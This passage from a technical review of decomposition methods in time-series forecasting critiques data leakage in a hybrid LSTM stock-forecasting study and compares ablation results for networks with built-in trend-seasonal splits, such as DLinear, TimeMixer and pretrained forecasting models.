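$$\frac{1/\sqrt{2\pi}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi-1}}\approx 0.68$$

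The last column of the table adjusts this figure for each series' average return in 2023.

| Series | RMSE, LSTM | RMSE, full hybrid | Change | Sharpe ratio, full hybrid | Sharpe ratio, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | 36.35 | 11.91 | −67% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| CSI 500 | 50.99 | 19.98 | −61% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Apple | 2.85 | 0.89 | −69% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Alphabet | 2.62 | 0.85 | −68% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
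| S&P 500 | 4.24 | 1.34 | −69% | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The hybrid achieved 84% to 93% of the ratio that perfect knowledge of the market's direction would give. Real returns include more extreme moves than a normal distribution, which would lower that maximum and bring the hybrid even closer to it. A daily ratio of 0.66 corresponds to about 10.5 a year, which is highly implausible for trading based on ten days of closing prices.

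Without decomposition, the LSTM's average Sharpe ratio was about zero, as one would expect if past prices contain little useful information. The components drew on future prices, so the contrast is better evidence of how valuable those prices are to a trader than of the value of decomposition. Lu and Zhang see it as confirmation that decomposition is the "decisive factor" in profitable trading.

Even leaked components did not help every model. The standard LSTM did worse with EEMD than without decomposition on all five series, and its RMSE for the CSI 500 rose from 51 to 127. The modified LSTM had an RMSE of 41 with EEMD, so the problem probably lay in training the standard network.

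The hybrid beat all 11 rivals on all five series at the 1% level, but the paper's Diebold–Mariano tests cannot detect the leakage because they use only the forecast errors, not the data behind the forecasts. To find out how much of the gain is real, the researchers would have to repeat the test using components computed only from past data in both training and testing, which means about 250 new splits for 2023 alone.

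## Splitting inside neural networks

Many recent forecasting networks split the series in one of their layers. The layer splits only the input window, so the components contain no data from after the forecast origin. In most of the tests below, the built-in split lowered the RMSE by 12% or less.

### DLinear step by step

DLinear, the linear model whose algebra an earlier section worked through, is the simplest case. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, introduced it. It makes a forecast as follows:

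1. Extend the window at both ends by repeating its first and last values.
2. Take a centred moving average at every time step. This is the trend.
3. Subtract the trend from the window to get the remainder.
4. For each future step, compute a weighted sum of all the trend values and another of all the remainder values.
5. Add the two sums.

For the factory's eight quarters, a three-point average centred on quarter 8 needs a ninth value, so the last value, 122, is repeated. The trend in quarter 8 is then $(104+122+122)/3=116$. In quarter 5 the trend is 112.7 and the remainder 2.3. If the trained model simply adds the latest trend value to the remainder from a year earlier, its forecast for quarter 9 is $116+2.3=118.3$. A trained model would normally spread its weights over many values.

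The repeated values cause a boundary effect inside the window. *EMForecaster* (2025) gives the formula for this padding. DLinear averages 25 values, so the latest observation has a weight of 13/25, or 52%, in the newest trend value. But the training inputs contain the same distortion, as with any window-only split.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the same linear model without a split. Both versions used the latest 336 values. The table shows some of their mean squared errors.

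| Data | Steps ahead | No split | DLinear | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 96 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0% |
| Traffic, hourly | 720 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0% |
| Flu-like illness, weekly | 24 | 1.947 | 2.215 | +14% |
| Flu-like illness, weekly | 36 | 2.182 | 1.963 | −10% |
| ETTh1, hourly | 720 | 0.624 | 0.472 | −24% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 96 | 0.082 | 0.081 | −1% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 720 | 0.964 | 0.643 | −33% |

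ETTh1 is one of four ETT datasets, which record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly, while ETTm1 and ETTm2 have a value every 15 minutes.

Toner and Darlow proved that both versions can produce exactly the same forecasts, so the large gains must come from differences in training. The gains are also inconsistent. For flu-like illness, the split made forecasts worse 24 weeks ahead but better 36 weeks ahead, and in the linear tests described earlier it made exchange-rate forecasts worse 720 days ahead.

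### Autoformer and TimeMixer

DLinear took its moving average from Autoformer, a 2021 network based on the transformer architecture. According to *Two Steps Forward and One Behind* (2023), Autoformer broke with the convention of splitting a series before modelling it by making the split an inner block of the network. The network therefore splits its own intermediate results repeatedly. Its encoder, which processes the input window, keeps only the seasonal part. The trend enters through the decoder, which produces the forecast (*Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework*, 2024).

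Autoformer has a built-in split, but it forecast electricity use less accurately than a linear model without one. For forecasts 96 hours ahead, Zeng and colleagues list an error of 0.201 for Autoformer and 0.140 for the linear model, though the linear model had a longer input window.

*TimeMixer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits a series at several time scales. Its network averages the input window into coarser versions, for example from hourly to daily data, and splits each version into trend and seasonal parts. It passes seasonal information from fine scales to coarse ones, because a weekly cycle consists of daily ones. It passes trend information the other way, because coarse scales show the trend with less noise. A separate predictor for each scale then forecasts the series, and the network adds up the forecasts.

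Their ablations can separate the effect of the split from the effect of the choice of directions. The table shows the best result for each design. SMAPE is a percentage error similar to MAPE, M4 is a collection of 100,000 series from a forecasting competition, and PEMS04 contains road traffic measured every five minutes.

| Design | M4, SMAPE | PEMS04, 12 steps, RMSE | ETTm1, 336 steps, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
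| Split, opposite directions | 11.72 | 30.92 | 0.390 |
| Split, same direction for both parts | 11.98 | 32.47 | 0.392 |
| No split | 11.97 | 34.81 | 0.393 |

On M4, splitting helped only when the network treated the two parts differently. On ETTm1, splitting made little difference. On the traffic data, it lowered the RMSE by 7% when the network used the same direction for both parts and by 11% when it used opposite directions.

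### What joint training changes

A network with a built-in split, unlike the classical three-step method, trains all its parts together on the error of the final forecast, so no part has to forecast its own component well.

DLinear shows this exactly. As before, let $D$ compute the moving average of a window $x$, and let $B$ and $C$ hold the weights for the remainder and the trend. Choose any matrix $P$, add $-PD$ to $B$ and $P(I-D)$ to $C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The forecast changes by

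$$-PD(x-Dx)+P(I-D)Dx=-P(D-D^2)x+P(D-D^2)x=0$$

The two outputs change, but their sum stays the same. Training on the sum therefore cannot determine what each output should be.

*A Hybrid Loss Framework for Decomposition-based Time Series Forecasting Methods* (2024) treats this freedom as a weakness. On ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2, the trend forecasts of DLinear and two transformers were two to five times worse than their seasonal forecasts. The paper suggests that training on the total error can neglect some components. But a slow trend can be harder to forecast far ahead than a regular cycle, and errors in the two forecasts can cancel, so the gap doesn't prove that training this way harms the final forecast.

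Some networks take the components as inputs instead of forecasting them. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply VMD to the infections observed so far. They extend the trend along a straight line, repeat the seasonal part and hold the remainder at its average. Three small networks turn these signals into changing rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity, and standard epidemic equations turn the rates into a forecast.

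On five datasets, their model had an RMSE 21% to 63% below that of the strongest rival with default settings. This comparison tests the whole model, including the epidemic equations, so it is weak evidence about the effect of VMD. The design also has the mismatch described in the section on past-only splitting. During training, the signals at each moment add up to the infection figure that the model has to match, but in the forecast period they are extrapolations.

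Splitting only the window doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. Nikseresht's protocol for forecasting tourist arrivals also keeps the test target out of scaling and model selection. A network with a built-in split needs the same precautions.

### Elaborate splits against a moving average

*Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting* (Panta, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of splitting a window of 96 values into seasonal and trend parts. The first uses a moving average. The second blends several moving averages of different lengths, with learned weights. The third uses a Fourier transform and treats the strongest frequencies as the seasonal part and the rest as the trend.

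They tried each split with iTransformer, an existing network, and with a small network of their own. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged here over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The river data are water levels from four stations in Louisiana.

| Data | Network | Moving average | Blend of averages | Fourier split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.245 |
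| Weather | Small network | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| River levels | iTransformer | 0.317 | 0.314 | 0.319 |
| River levels | Small network | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| ETTh2 | iTransformer | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.741 |
| ETTh2 | Small network | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.397 |

The elaborate splits reduced the average error by at most 3%, and the Fourier split doubled it for iTransformer on ETTh2. This may be because the strongest frequencies include very slow ones, so drift ends up in the seasonal part, which these networks don't adjust for changes in level. Panta and colleagues conclude that a moving average is enough.

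In *A Decomposable Forward Process in Diffusion Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, Caldas, Kumar and Soares (2026) see a hint in TimeMixer's ablations that Fourier splits work better than moving averages. Their own method uses a Fourier or wavelet split in a diffusion model, which learns to forecast by removing noise from examples. The method adds noise to the weakest components first, so the main cycles survive longest. They report consistent improvements over the usual way of adding noise, but that comparison doesn't include a moving average.

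The table above has no version without a split. Panta and colleagues also report that their full approach lowered the mean squared error of four existing models by about 10% on average, but besides changing the split, it adds a separate network for the trend and removes the normalisation (rescaling each window by its own average and spread) from the seasonal part. The error of DLinear, one of the four models, fell by 16% even though it already split the window with a moving average. However, the approach raised the error of PatchTST, a transformer, by 4% to 9% for river levels at the three longer horizons.

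### A split that the network learns

*Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (Patil, Fenn and Xu, 2026) replaces a fixed moving average with filters whose weights the network learns. One filter extracts the trend $T$ from the window $X$. Another extracts a slow seasonal part $S_c$ from $X-T$, and a third extracts a faster seasonal part $S_f$ from $X-T-S_c$. The residual is whatever remains, so the four components add up exactly to the window.

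The network turns short segments of each component into points in a curved space, predicts where the points will move, merges the four predictions and converts the result into one forecast. It never produces a separate forecast of each component in the units of the data.

They trained the network with and without the split on air quality data from two sites, Shunyi and Wan, and on weather data. One variant of the network forecasts all future segments in parallel, and the other forecasts them one after another. The table shows how much the split reduced the mean squared error.

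| Data | Variant | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, Shunyi | Parallel | 4.9% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Air quality, Shunyi | Sequential | 4.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Air quality, Wan | Parallel | 3.5% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Air quality, Wan | Sequential | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Weather | Parallel | 22.9% | 13.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Weather | Sequential | 14.4% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 7.1% |

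The split helped in all 24 cases. With the parallel variant, the gain was largest at the longest horizon on air quality and at the shortest on weather. The weather data have a value every 10 minutes and the air-quality data have one every hour, so 96 steps cover 16 hours of weather but four days of air quality.

The smaller gains are uncertain. For Wan at 96 steps, the split lowered the parallel variant's error from 0.717 to 0.692. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.727 for what appears to be the same model with the split, which is worse than without it. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, since Patil and colleagues report little variation between training runs.

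The gain on weather is large partly because the parallel variant performed poorly without the split. Its average error was then 0.252, higher than DLinear's 0.242. With the split, its error was 0.218, almost the same as the 0.219 of TimeBase, the best competing model.

### The size of the gains

Other ablations also give mixed results. *DecompKAN* (2026) reports, from a single training run, that removing a built-in split raised the mean squared error 96 steps ahead by 1.8% on Weather, 3.4% on ETTm2 and 0.3% on ETTh1. Removing the normalisation raised the error more on all three. *DSAT-HD* (2025) likewise describes a minor effect on Weather and Traffic and a significant one on ETTm2.

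*NPMixer* (2026) uses a wavelet split. Removing it raised the average error most on ETTh2, from 0.309 to 0.347. *DeMa* (2026) uses a Fourier-based split, and removing it raised the error from 0.382 to 0.415 on Traffic and from 0.061 to 0.097 on PEMS04.

Most of these figures are mean squared errors, while those in earlier sections are mainly RMSEs. If a split cuts the mean squared error by a share $p$, it cuts the RMSE by a share $1-\sqrt{1-p}$, which is roughly half as much when $p$ is small. The table converts the results for comparison with the earlier ones.

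| Network | Data | RMSE change from the split |
|---|---|---|
| DecompKAN | Weather, ETTm2, ETTh1 | 0% to −2% |
| TimeMixer | ETTm1 | 0% |
| TimeMixer | PEMS04 | −11% |
| Learned split, both variants | Air quality | −1% to −4% |
| Learned split, both variants | Weather | −4% to −12% |
| NPMixer | ETTh2 | −6% |
| DeMa | Traffic | −4% |
| DeMa | PEMS04 | −21% |

VMDNet's gain of about 4% on Polish electricity demand fits this range. The LSTM in Jiang and colleagues' tests gained 38% to 97% with leaked components, and the wind studies that split the whole series, or probably did, reported gains of 38% to 61%. The data and networks differ, but even the largest gain in the table is well below 38%.

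The table may still overstate what a split contributes. Researchers tend to keep a module only if it helps, and they usually tune the network with the module in place. Removing the split can also make the network smaller, as it did with VMDNet.

Splitting may help more when a series has a clear trend. *PPDL* (2026) forecasts the share of an app's users who keep using it, which declines over time. Splitting off the trend lowered the MAPE from 5.7% to 4.0% for one app and from 5.9% to 5.1% for another. The average reduction was 19%.

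### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one from its history, without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, compares three such models, Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, with older statistical and neural methods on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. All three had lower overall errors than every older method listed, so they are a demanding test of whether splitting still helps.

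*Time series saliency maps* (2025) gave TimesFM an artificial series with an exponential trend and a seasonal cycle, and used STL to analyse the forecast. The model underestimated the trend and made smaller errors on the seasonal cycle. Forecasting the trend separately could correct the underestimate, but a single artificial series is weak evidence that this would help with real data.

Researchers have added splits both before and inside pretrained models. *Zero-shot Load Forecasting for Integrated Energy Systems* (2025) splits energy demand into trend, season and residual before passing it to a pretrained language model. *Personalized Federated Sparse Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) puts the split inside Chronos-2, MOMENT and Moirai. A fixed moving average separates the model's internal representation of the series into a smooth part and a remainder, and trainable layers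 recombine them. These designs show that a split can be added to a pretrained model, but not how much it improves accuracy.

*SIFT* (2026) uses a trend-season split while further training (fine-tuning) two pretrained models, Timer and UniTS, on the data to be forecast. On one dataset, Timer's mean squared error was 4% lower than with the best other fine-tuning method when forecasting 96 steps ahead, and 7% lower at 192 steps. For UniTS, the differences were only 0.3% and 1%. These figures measure the whole fine-tuning method, of which the split is one part. According to the paper, the benefit may depend on how well the split separates trend from season, particularly when a series is highly irregular or mixes several time scales.
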